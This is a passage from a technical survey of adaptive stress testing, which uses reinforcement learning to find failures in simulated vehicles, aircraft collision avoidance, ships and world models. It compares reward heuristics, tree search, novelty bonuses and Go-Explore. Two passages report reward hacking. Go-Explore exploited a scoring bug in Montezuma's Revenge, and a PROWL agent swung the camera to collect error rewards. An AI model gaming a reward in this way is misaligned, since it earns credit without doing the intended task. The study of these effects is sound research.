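The crosswalk heuristic is close to potential-based shaping. With $\gamma = 1$, let $\Phi$ be $-\beta$ times the distance, and zero once a collision has occurred. Each failing run then gains $\beta d_0$, where $d_0$ is the initial distance, and each safe run gains $\beta d_0 - \beta d_T$, where $d_T$ is the final distance. Apart from the constant $\beta d_0$, this is the crosswalk heuristic. The potential isn't zero at the end of a safe run, which breaks the rule about final states and is why the heuristic could rank the harmless policy above the one that usually causes a collision.

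Shaping that follows the rule moves reward to earlier steps but leaves the total as sparse as before. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if a task gives a reward only at the goal, all runs that miss the goal still have the same return. A solver that scores only complete runs therefore gains nothing from the shaping, but one that learns the value of each step can use the early signals.

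Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates (Q-values) come from the potential. For this second kind of solver, shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with a better or worse first guess.

A poorly chosen potential can be useless. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a grid containing lava while seeing only nearby squares. A potential based on the length of the shortest safe path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance did no better than the sparse reward, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. All 20 runs with a bonus that was not potential-based failed to learn the task. In failure search, the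 distance between car and pedestrian resembles straight-line distance in the grid, because the easiest way to bring the two closer may lead to a stopped car instead of a failure.

Shaping also needs access to the state, because the solver, or a program between it and the simulator, must compute $\Phi$ after every decision. The failure flag doesn't contain the positions needed for this. The history of disturbances identifies the state, but calculating a distance from it requires running the simulator and reading the positions. The crosswalk heuristic needs only one distance at the end of each run, but the three functions of the AST interface don't provide even that.

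### Robustness in temporal logic

Engineers can also derive a score from the definition of failure. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the distance always stays above $d$". Each statement has a robustness $\rho$, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies it. For this statement,

$$\rho = \min_{t}\,(\text{distance}_t - d).$$

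A positive value means the run satisfied the requirement with that much to spare, and a negative value means it failed. With $d$ = 0.2 m, the near miss has a robustness of 0.1 and the stopped car 0.8. In more complex statements, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned robustness into a reward for each step,

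$$r_t = e^{-\rho_t} - 1,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the margin at step $t$. The reward is close to −1 when the system is far from a violation, 0 at the boundary, and positive beyond it. The sum approximates the search for the smallest margin, because the exponential gives small margins the most weight.

They tested a simulated automatic transmission, with the solver controlling throttle and brake. For each of nine requirements, they compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, A3C and double DQN, with two standard optimisers, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method. Each method had 20 attempts of up to 200 runs. For the requirement that the car never exceed a speed limit, double DQN found a violation in every attempt, with a median of 63 runs, while neither optimiser ever found one. Reinforcement learning needed significantly fewer runs on five of the nine requirements.

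Reinforcement learning did worse than the cross-entropy method on a requirement that the transmission stay in first gear for a while after shifting into it. The cross-entropy method succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for A3C and 10 per cent for double DQN. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that the discrete variables in this requirement make reinforcement learning less effective. Because a gear is either right or wrong, robustness gives little more guidance than a signal that only marks whether a failure occurred.

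The formula for the reward can also mislead the solver when the quantities are continuous. If $\rho_t$ is in metres, moving from a margin of 20 m to 10 m raises the reward by only 0.00005, while moving from 2 m to 1 m raises it by 0.23. The reward therefore gives the solver little guidance until the run is close to failure. Summing the reward over steps can also rank a safe run above a failing one. A safe run that keeps a margin of 1 m for 50 steps scores about −31.6, while a run that stays far away for 49 steps and violates the requirement by 0.5 m in one step scores about −48.4. Akazaki and colleagues stop at the first violation, so they don't need to rank failures, but before then their solver may learn to stay near the boundary.

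Whether robustness counts as hand-designed depends on which part of it one considers. The rules for combining values are automatic, but an engineer still chooses the quantities and their scales. Take the rule against near mid-air collisions, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its robustness at any moment is

$$\max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100).$$

Aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically get a robustness score of 2,500. Aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 1,000 feet apart vertically score 1,500, which counts as closer to failure. If the engineer divides each margin by its threshold, the scores become 5 and 9, so the first pair now counts as closer, even though both versions define the same failures. A robustness reward is less arbitrary than a distance chosen by hand, but it still depends on the designer's judgement of what counts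 as close to failure.

The survey by Corso and colleagues lists this sensitivity to scale among the defects of robustness, along with abrupt changes in its slope. It describes remedies including smooth approximations and a method that scores each variable separately and chooses which one to optimise next. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), researchers still usually treat falsification as minimising robustness, even though the function is generally neither smooth nor convex, so a search can get stuck at a local minimum. Computing robustness also requires the simulator to report the quantities in the formula, so a solver that receives only a failure flag cannot use it.

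### Rewards that change which failures count

Some additions to the reward are meant to change which failures the search finds. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) adds to the reward to stop AST from returning unavoidable collisions and near-copies of the same failure.

To handle unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that classifies each of the car's responses as proper or improper. They restricted E to collisions in which the share of time steps with improper behaviour exceeded a chosen threshold, and they replaced the final distance with this share. The printed reward subtracts the share, which would penalise the improper driving they were looking for, but their explanation implies that it should be added.

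They then trained a policy with each reward and sampled 1,000 disturbance sequences from each policy. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. The new definition of E guarantees improper behavior in every recorded collision, so the more useful finding is that the solver could reach such failures at all. In one such failure, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

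Against repetition, they paid the solver for a failure whose path differed from the failures it had already found. The test had two cars and two pedestrians, and the solver, a tree search, returned 25 failures under each reward:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian causes the failure | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

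In all 25 failures under the ordinary reward, a pedestrian approached a stopped car. The ordinary reward included the final distance, which encourages this behaviour. However, E also included any approach within 0.5 m, and there was no test without the heuristic, so the experiment can't show whether the heuristic or the definition of E was responsible. The counts come from one search per reward.

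With the reward for difference, the solver found ten failures that might point to defects in the cars. But the best-scoring failure is no longer the most likely one, and each failure's score depends on what the solver found earlier. Engineers looking for defects may accept this, but they can't report the result as the most likely failure.

### The case for heuristics

Despite these defects, a search with a heuristic reward can need the least computation to find a first failure. Koren and colleagues' neural-network solver, which had the final distance in its reward, converged in 800,000 simulator steps with one pedestrian and a million with two. They don't report a search without the distance, so they give no measurements to support their claim that it speeds up convergence.

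Koren and Kochenderfer report that all three of their solvers found failures quickly with the heuristic, and that the neural-network solver found none in a harder scenario without it. This comparison doesn't isolate the heuristic's effect either, because they also moved the pedestrian's starting point. In the scenario with the heuristic, the pedestrian would have collided with the car even without any disturbance.

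Theory gives heuristic rewards better support. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a graded score kept the effective horizon almost constant as the task grew longer, and a good heuristic turns a yes-or-no result into such a score. Some methods for estimating the probability of failure also need a graded score to divide a rare failure into less rare stages.

A heuristic can't produce a false alarm, because the simulator confirms every failure, whatever led the solver to it. But a bad heuristic wastes computing and makes the solver miss failures. Heuristics are therefore fairly safe for finding defects, but risky when an unsuccessful search is supposed to show that the system is safe.

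### Flat rewards in well-trained agents

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that reward stops being a useful guide to failures when the system under test is good. They test agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the reward they discuss is the tested agent's own. Many testing methods look for situations in which the agent earns little reward, assuming that failures are nearby, but a well-trained agent earns a high reward in almost every situation. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns exactly 500.

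Their alternative, Prior Random Testing (PRT), ignores rewards. Each test is a start configuration, which PRT chooses one dimension at a time, setting each value about as far as possible from those in earlier tests. If the tests so far have used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next value is at or near 1, and the one after is near 0.5. This favours extreme values, which are often the hardest. If a human tester expects failures elsewhere, a mapping moves the focus there.

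Lin and colleagues tested agents on four tasks, in which the agents failed between 56 and 226 of every 100,000 random tests. Besides Cart Pole, the tasks were landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and keeping a walking robot upright (Humanoid). The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD all use rewards.

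| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

PRT needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing. In Cart Pole, the reward-guided methods needed three to five times as many tests as random testing, which fits the argument about flat rewards. In Lunar Lander, they did slightly worse than random testing. Rewards varied there, but some of the lowest came from successful landings in the centre of the test range, away from the failures.

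Mountain Car shows that a high success rate doesn't make a reward useless unless the reward is also flat or misleading among the successful runs. The car's reward falls with every step it needs, so successful runs earn different rewards, and those close to failures earn low ones. MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests, far fewer than PRT needed, but this excludes the 2,000 random tests it first ran to collect data. Random testing needed only slightly more than 2,000 tests to find a failure.

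PRT still needs human guidance. The tester guesses which tasks are hard, so the heuristic shapes the choice of tests instead of the reward, and it can be wrong there too. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues directed PRT to the middle of the range, but the failures lay to one side. They attribute PRT's slower search partly to this error.

The results also don't carry over directly to AST. PRT chooses a start configuration and does not intervene during the run, while an AST solver chooses a disturbance at every step. PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant on Humanoid, which has 47 dimensions, whereas a crosswalk run with 50 decisions has 300 dimensions.

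## Tree search, policy gradients and novelty bonuses without a heuristic

AST solvers choose a disturbance at every step of a run, and most learn to do so through Monte Carlo tree search or policy gradients. Tree search records the disturbances it has tried and the returns that followed. Policy-gradient solvers train a neural network to propose disturbances. Both can run on the failure flag and the likelihood term alone, but that reward gives them little guidance before the first failure. The standard remedy is to add novelty bonuses, which reward a solver for reaching unfamiliar states.

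### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores its experience in a tree. The root is the start state, each branch is a disturbance, and each node stands for the history of disturbances that leads to it. Every iteration simulates one run in four stages:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the solver follows branches that already exist. At a node $h$ it picks the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of
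$$Q(h,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,x)}}.$$
Here $Q(h,x)$ is the average return that earlier runs collected after taking the branch, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(h,x)$ is the number of those visits that took the branch, and $c$ is a constant.
2. Expansion. When the run reaches a history that isn't in the tree, the solver adds a node for it.
3. Rollout. The solver picks the remaining disturbances at random until the run fails or reaches the horizon. In tree search, "rollout" means only this random part of the run.
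4. Backpropagation. The solver adds up the rewards and updates the counts and averages of every branch along the path.

The square root in the selection formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for branches with fewer visits. Suppose the penalty for a safe run is 10,000, $c$ is 100, and the likelihood term is small enough to ignore. One branch has 30 visits and a single collision, so its average is −9,667 and its bonus is 34. Another has 5 visits and no collisions, so its average is −10,000 and its bonus is 84. Adding the bonus to the average gives scores of −9,633 and −9,916, so the solver picks the first branch. Without that one collision, the scores would be −9,966 and −9,916, and the solver would pick the second branch because it has fewer visits.

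The best run may occur during a random rollout, which the tree doesn't record. Lee and colleagues therefore store the disturbances of the best run separately and return that run at the end.

### Continuous disturbances and random seeds

If disturbances are continuous, a solver that draws a new one on every visit will never take the same branch twice, so each branch's average will come from a single run. Progressive widening solves this by limiting the number of branches. The solver adds a new disturbance at a node only while the node has fewer than $kN(h)^{a}$ branches, where $N(h)$ is the number of visits to the node, and otherwise reuses an old one. With Lee and colleagues' settings, $k = 0.5$ and $a = 0.85$, a node can have about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

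Each branch of their tree is a random seed that stands in for a disturbance. The solver picks new seeds uniformly, so each disturbance comes from the simulator's own probability model. Using seeds makes the method easy to attach to existing software but restricts the search in two ways.

Unlikely disturbances rarely enter the tree. With 320 seeds at the root, a particular one-in-a-thousand disturbance has only about a 27 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The solver also cannot adjust a promising disturbance. If seed 41 makes the pedestrian slow down a little, seed 42 may make the pedestrian speed up, so the solver has to keep drawing seeds until one produces a stronger slowdown.

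### How the tree thins out

Each run adds at most one node to the tree, so 2,000 runs produce at most 2,000 nodes, however long the runs are. Even if there are only two disturbances to choose from at each step, a complete tree of about that size covers just the first ten decisions. In a run of 50 decisions, the solver would choose the other 40 at random.

Progressive widening with the settings above makes the tree even shallower. If the visits spread evenly, the root has about 320 branches with about six visits each. A node with six visits has two or three branches, and the tree ends after four or five levels.

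A tree can grow much deeper along one path if the returns there are clearly better. But without a heuristic, returns differ only in the likelihood term until the first failure is found. Because new seeds and random rollouts both draw disturbances from the simulator's own model, the search then resembles random sampling, except that it repeats some early disturbances. A shallow tree is therefore enough only when the effective horizon is short, so that random continuations of a promising start often end in failure.

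### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest early application of tree search in AST did use a heuristic. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. TCAS was the collision-avoidance system that large aircraft carried at the time. Both systems monitor nearby aircraft and advise the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate.

The simulator made one decision per second for up to 50 seconds. It took the aircraft's starting positions and speeds from a statistical model built from radar data. The seeds determined how the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed when they had no advice. After receiving advice, the simulated pilots waited five seconds and then followed it perfectly, but their turns and changes in airspeed remained random.

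The reward had three parts: a constant for a near mid-air collision, the log-probability of each disturbance, and, for runs without a failure, a penalty equal to the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach. One failure had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so its log-probabilities added up to about −40. If the distance was in feet, the unit that defines the failure, a run in which the aircraft missed each other by 1,000 feet lost 1,000 points. The distance term was therefore the main guide to the first failure.

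In another set of tests, they ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and searched for runs in which only one failed.

| Test | Starting situations | Runs per situation | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | in 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | in 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 runs from 10 situations |
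| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 runs from 22 situations |

The last two rows count failures among the ten best runs from each situation. They favour ACAS X, but the counts are small and several failures share a starting situation.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so following the advice sent the aircraft towards the danger. In some failures with three aircraft, all three were told to follow the same vertical rate and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause this problem.

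Lee and colleagues also gave tree search and random sampling equal computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more failures as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any budget. This shows that tree search with a distance term can work over 50 decisions, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tree because the comparison didn't include tree search without the distance term. Lee and colleagues note that a large constant can replace the distance when no suitable measure exists, but expect a good measure to speed up the search greatly.

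### A recurrent network as the solver

A neural-network policy can also work without the simulator's state if it has a memory. Koren and Kochenderfer introduced such a solver for AST in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019). At each step, the network receives the start conditions, the previous disturbance and its memory, which is a list of numbers carried over from the last step. It outputs an updated memory and a probability distribution for the next disturbance.

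The usual design is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which uses learned gates to control what its memory keeps, adds and outputs. Simpler recurrent networks tend to lose information over many steps because the training signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through the run.

This solver has two advantages over a tree of seeds. It can respond similarly to similar histories, so what it learns in one run can help in another. It can also make a disturbance slightly stronger or weaker by shifting the distribution it draws from.

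PPO trains the network on batches of runs. For each disturbance it calculates the advantage $A$, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and the ratio $r$ between the disturbance's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It then maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where "clip" limits $r$ to the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. A positive advantage raises the probability of a disturbance and a negative one lowers it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding a change once it exceeds 20 per cent, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much.

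### An update without any failures

The three-step crosswalk example shows what PPO learns from a batch of four runs, none of which ends in a collision. The untrained policy picks each disturbance with probability one third. The example uses the batch average as the expected return, whereas PPO normally estimates it with a second network.

| Disturbances | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| keep, keep, keep | −10,000.32 | +2.85 |
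| slow, keep, keep | −10,002.62 | +0.55 |
| turn back, keep, keep | −10,004.82 | −1.65 |
| slow, slow, keep | −10,004.92 | −1.75 |

The penalty of 10,000 cancels out when PPO subtracts the average, so the advantages depend only on the likelihood term. For the first decision, they add up to +2.85 for keeping pace, −1.20 for slowing down and −1.65 for turning back. For the second, they are +1.75 for keeping pace and −1.75 for slowing down. The third decision doesn't change, because all four runs made the same choice. The update therefore makes the pedestrian walk more steadily, although the batch contains no evidence that this leads to a collision.

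Giving the likelihood term a smaller weight may not help, because many implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation. A likelihood term a thousand times smaller would then produce the same update. Clipping only delays the drift, since nine reductions of 20 per cent still take the probability of slowing down from one third to below 5 per cent.

A single failure would greatly change the update. If the collision, with a return of −2.62, replaced the last run in the table, its advantage would be about +7,500 and each safe run's would be about −2,500. Until it finds a failure, PPO usually relies on an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that counteracts the drift but doesn't guide the search towards failure.

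### Ships that try to cause a collision

Recent work with recurrent solvers still relies on heuristic rewards. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by letting a solver steer two other ships. The solver couldn't see inside the simulator's separate modules, but it observed the ships' positions, headings and speeds, and some of the tested ship's commands.

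The solver set intermediate waypoints for the two ships, choosing a new one only after a ship came within 300 m of its previous waypoint. Each ship had at most five waypoints, so the solver made at most ten decisions per run.

The reward guided the solver throughout the run:

- Steering towards an interception earned a bonus. If interception was impossible, the solver received a penalty based on the closest distance so far.
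- Sharp changes between successive waypoint angles cost points. This term took the place of AST's likelihood term.
- A run that ended without a failure cost more the farther the ships were from the tested ship at the end.

Sitorus and colleagues compared recurrent PPO with ordinary PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and rewards randomness more directly. They trained each solver five times for ten million decisions on 100 traffic situations. Each score is the percentage of 100 situations in which the solver caused a collision with the tested ship.

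| Solver | Average score | Standard deviation | Range | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 2.2 | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2% | 5.0 | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| SAC | 51.8% | 5.4 | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Sitorus and colleagues say the recurrent network copes better with limited observations, but the evidence is weak. Its lead over ordinary PPO is 1.6 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points. Its scores also varied less, but five training runs are too few to establish this with confidence. Memory may have mattered little here because the observations already contained most of the information a ship needs to intercept another.

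SAC found fewer collisions overall, but it found one that both PPO solvers missed, in a situation where the tested ship was much faster than the others. SAC sent one of the slower ships off at a much wider angle and then turned it sharply, while the PPO solvers kept to straighter courses. This suggests that extra exploration can still help when a reward guides every decision.

The trained solver also depended heavily on the system it had trained against. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the collision-avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, the recurrent solver's score fell from 68 to 19 per cent. Another ten million decisions of training on both versions raised it to 55 per cent. The tested system could respond to only one ship at a time, which was a known weakness. The results show that learned solvers can exploit such a weakness when they have hints and make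 at most ten decisions, but not whether they could find an unknown defect without hints and over more decisions.

### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus gives the solver something to pursue when the task's own reward is flat. The simplest version counts visits to each state and adds

$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

to the reward, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The exploration term in tree search works in a similar way, but it counts visits to branches and affects only which branch the solver selects.

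In AST, the bonus has to outweigh the likelihood term. At the crosswalk, the likelihood term is 4.5 lower for turning back than for keeping pace. If $\beta$ is 10 and turning back leads to a new state, the bonus exceeds this difference for the first four visits and then falls below it. The solver therefore has about four chances to explore what follows the new state before steady walking gives the higher reward again.

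Exact counts don't work with continuous states, because the solver almost never sees the same state twice. Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates familiarity instead. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict that list from the states the solver has visited, and the bonus is its prediction error:

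$$b(s) = \lVert g(s) - f(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the fixed network and $g$ is the one that learns. The error tends to be small for states that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones.

Both methods need more information than AST's basic interface provides. If the solver has access only to its own disturbances, every history of continuous disturbances is new, so every count is one and the solver can earn bonuses without reaching new situations. A useful bonus therefore usually requires positions, speeds or some other description of the scene.

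If the novelty bonus stays large, the highest-scoring run may be an unusual one instead of the most likely failure. Testers can avoid this by using the bonus to find a first failure, then removing it while the solver looks for more likely ones.

### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, who published the exploration algorithm Go-Explore in 2019, identified two reasons why novelty bonuses can fail on long tasks.

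They call the first detachment. Suppose the solver begins to explore two kinds of crosswalk run, one where the pedestrian stops in the road and one where the pedestrian turns back, and then spends many batches on the first kind. Meanwhile, the network may forget how to reach the farthest point it had explored in the second. The early states on that path are already familiar, so they no longer give much of a bonus, and the solver has no incentive to return to the unexplored states beyond them.

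Derailment occurs when a solver still has a learned path to a promising state but fails to follow it. The solver has to vary its disturbances at random to discover anything new, and this also disrupts the steps it needs to repeat to return to that state. If each decision has a 10 per cent chance of spoiling the path, the solver reaches a state 50 decisions away in 0.5 per cent of runs and one 100 decisions away in 0.003 per cent. Less randomness makes the return more reliable but reduces exploration afterwards.

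A tree of seeds largely avoids both problems. It keeps every node, and replaying a node's seeds reproduces its state exactly. But the search can return only to nodes in the tree, and after a few thousand runs without a failure, most of these are close to the start.

### Whether unfamiliar situations are more dangerous

Even perfect exploration helps a failure search only if new situations lead to failures often enough. There are two reasons to expect this in some systems. A system that learned its behaviour from data is likely to make more mistakes in situations where it had few examples. Ordinary testing also removes failures from common situations first, so the failures that remain in a mature system tend to be in rare situations.

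Neither reason applies to every system. The crosswalk controller's defect showed up in an everyday situation, with people about to step off the kerb. Novelty is also measured against the states the solver has already visited, so at the start of a search every state is new, including those that the system's engineers have tested thousands of times.

Another problem with novelty bonuses is that most unfamiliar states are not dangerous. For example, a pedestrian who walks away from the road earns a bonus for each new position, even though the car has nothing to avoid. Novelty is most useful when the state description leaves out such harmless variation, but choosing what to leave out requires some of the human judgement that the bonus was meant to replace.

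### Agents that search for errors in world models

*PROWL*, from the company Odyssey, shows how a search for unusual behaviour can go wrong. It tests a world model, a neural network that predicts the next frames of a video from earlier frames and a player's actions. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) first trained a world model on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then used PPO to train an agent whose actions made the model's predictions fail.

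The agent plays in the real game while the world model predicts what the same actions will produce. At the end of a run, the agent's reward depends on the difference between the predicted and real images and on errors in the predicted motion. This reward measures the tested system's errors directly, so it is not a novelty bonus in the usual sense. But the errors tend to be larger for behaviour that was rare in the recordings, so the agent still has an incentive to behave unusually.

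To limit this, Güzel and colleagues penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy that imitates human players. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is closely related to AST's likelihood term. If $\pi$ is the solver's policy and $p$ is the reference distribution, then

$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log p(x)] + H(\pi),$$

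where $H(\pi)$, the entropy, measures how random the policy is. The first term on the right is the average likelihood reward, and the second is an entropy bonus of equal weight.

This difference matters before the solver finds its first failure. In the three-step example, the likelihood term alone pushes the policy towards keeping pace every time. With only the KL penalty, the policy moves towards the model's own probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so unlikely disturbances continue to occur at their normal rate. The solver then does no worse than random sampling, although it gets no guidance towards failure. The entropy bonus also changes the objective, so the best policy may spread its choices over several failures instead of repeating the most likely one.

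Güzel and colleagues compared three strengths of the penalty. With the weakest, the agent got stuck swinging the camera around rapidly instead of exploring more widely. Late in training, it moved the camera about twice as fast as the other agents did. The world model predicted these movements badly, so the agent earned high rewards, but training the model on them did little to improve it elsewhere. The agent found none of the 27 new combinations of actions that the other agents discovered.

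The search was more useful with stronger penalties. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026), Odyssey's announcement of the method, describes a 180-degree turn followed by a dash, a sequence that was absent from the human recordings and made the original model's predictions break down. After further training on the discovered failures, one version of the world model had a prediction error of 0.629 on three new Minecraft tasks, compared with 0.645 for a model given the same amount of extra training on runs by the reference policy. The gap is only about 2.5 per cent, and Güzel and colleagues trained each version once, so chance could account for some of it.

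PROWL avoids the hardest part of AST's problem because every run produces a graded error, so the agent can learn from its first batch. This error can be measured only because the real game supplies the correct answer for each frame. A search for failures of a driving controller has only the failure flag, with no correct answer to compare against. Güzel and colleagues also list longer horizons as an open problem, since searching over more steps could make the agent's training unstable.

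## Go-Explore and the return to stored positions

Detachment and derailment occur because a learning solver stores the path to a promising situation in a network's weights, and must follow that path while also acting at random. Go-Explore instead records the steps that led to each new situation, returns to it by repeating them exactly, and only then tries something new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced the algorithm for video games in *Go-Explore* (2019), and Koren and Kochenderfer adapted it to AST in 2020.

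### The exploration phase

Go-Explore groups similar situations into cells. One cell might contain every moment at which a game character stands in the same small square of the same room. An archive holds one entry per cell, with the moves that led there, the score collected on the way and, if the simulator allows it, a saved copy of the simulator's state. The archive starts with only the start state and grows by repeating four steps:

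1. Select a cell at random, giving higher probabilities to promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. Return to it without any random variation, by loading the saved state or replaying the moves.
3. Explore from there. Ecoffet and colleagues used random moves for up to 100 frames, with a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous move at each frame.
4. Update the archive. Every new cell gets an entry. If the run reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, the new path replaces the old one.

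This phase doesn't need a neural network. It removes derailment because an exact replay always succeeds. It also limits detachment because a cell stays in the archive even if the solver spends a long time elsewhere.

Returning exactly to a stored position requires a deterministic simulator, and the solutions found this way can be fragile. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of crossing a busy highway. If the traffic is identical in every run, the algorithm can learn to run between the cars at the right moments and ignore a safe bridge nearby. Go-Explore therefore needs a second phase to play a game well, in which it trains a network to cope with randomness. A search for failures can skip this phase, because a single reproducible run that ends in failure is a valid result.

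### Montezuma's Revenge and the treasure room

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Monte Carlo tree search had scored zero on it, and the best methods with novelty bonuses averaged about 11,500 points.

Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grey image with eight levels of brightness, and treated screens with the same image as one cell. They ran the exploration phase 100 times for 1.2 billion frames each. It solved the first level in 57 runs and visited an average of 35 rooms. The average score was 57,439, but this isn't comparable with earlier results because the game was deterministic. After the second phase, the trained networks averaged 43,763 in a version with randomness, compared with 34,900 for a human expert.

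Exploration improved much further with more informative cells, which recorded the character's position, room, level and keys. All 50 runs with these cells solved at least seven levels. Solving the first level took 58 million frames on average, compared with 640 million in the successful runs with grey pictures.

The search also accidentally found a little-known bug in the treasure room at the end of a level. The game normally moves the player out of this room after some time, but a particular sequence of moves prevents this, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring path exploited the bug, so Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter out such paths before the second phase.

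Go-Explore found this bug without being told to look for bugs, which is encouraging for failure search. But the bug stood out only because it raised the score. Go-Explore could have triggered a bug that did not affect the score without anyone noticing. Runs with the more informative cells exploited the bug less because their selection rule favoured cells in the highest level reached so far. A rule that speeds up progress through a game can therefore lead the search away from a bug.

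### Cells for a black box

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that Go-Explore could search simulators for a varied collection of catastrophes. In AST, however, the solver often can't read the state that a cell is supposed to summarise. Koren and Kochenderfer instead identify each cell by the step number and the latest disturbance:

$$\text{index} = \text{hash}([t, \tilde{x}_t]),$$

where $\tilde{x}_t$ is the disturbance after rounding to one of a limited number of values, and the hash function turns the pair into a key for looking up the cell. All runs with a similar disturbance at step 30 share a cell, whatever happened in the first 29 steps.

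This keeps the archive small. With $K$ possible rounded disturbances and $T$ decisions, there are $K \cdot T$ cells, compared with $K^T$ complete histories. For three disturbances and 50 decisions, that is 150 cells instead of about 7 × 10²³ histories. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of cells but squares the number of histories.

The archive is this small because it ignores most of what happened in a run. Suppose the pedestrian slows down for 29 steps and then keeps pace at step 30 in one run, but keeps pace throughout in another. Both runs fall in the same cell at step 30, although the scenes may be very different. The archive keeps the history with the higher score, which before the first failure is the more probable one. It therefore discards the run with the slower pedestrian, even if that run was much closer to a collision.

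How often this happens depends on the rounding. If the solver rounds each of the six numbers in a crosswalk disturbance to two levels, there are 64 possible disturbances and 3,200 cells over 50 steps. With ten levels, there are a million disturbances and 50 million cells, so two runs almost never share a cell, and the archive becomes a list of nearly every history tried. Koren and Kochenderfer don't report how finely they rounded.

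To return to a cell, the solver resets the simulator and replays the stored disturbances, then draws new ones uniformly from the permitted range. Replaying can require a lot of simulation in long games. Ecoffet and colleagues estimate that solving the first level of Montezuma's Revenge with greyscale images would have taken 33 billion frames with replays, about 50 times as many as with saved states. In AST, the horizon limits the length of each run, including the replay. With a 50-step horizon, replaying 30 steps and exploring for the remaining 20 takes as many steps as a fresh run.

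Tree search keeps most of its nodes near the start of the run, but Go-Explore can store a cell for every step of every run, including step 90 of 100. Only ten decisions remain from there, so if the scene is already dangerous, the solver has a reasonable chance of reaching a failure by choosing actions at random.

### How the solver selects a cell

Koren and Kochenderfer kept the part of the selection rule that favours neglected cells. The probability of selecting a cell $c$ is proportional to

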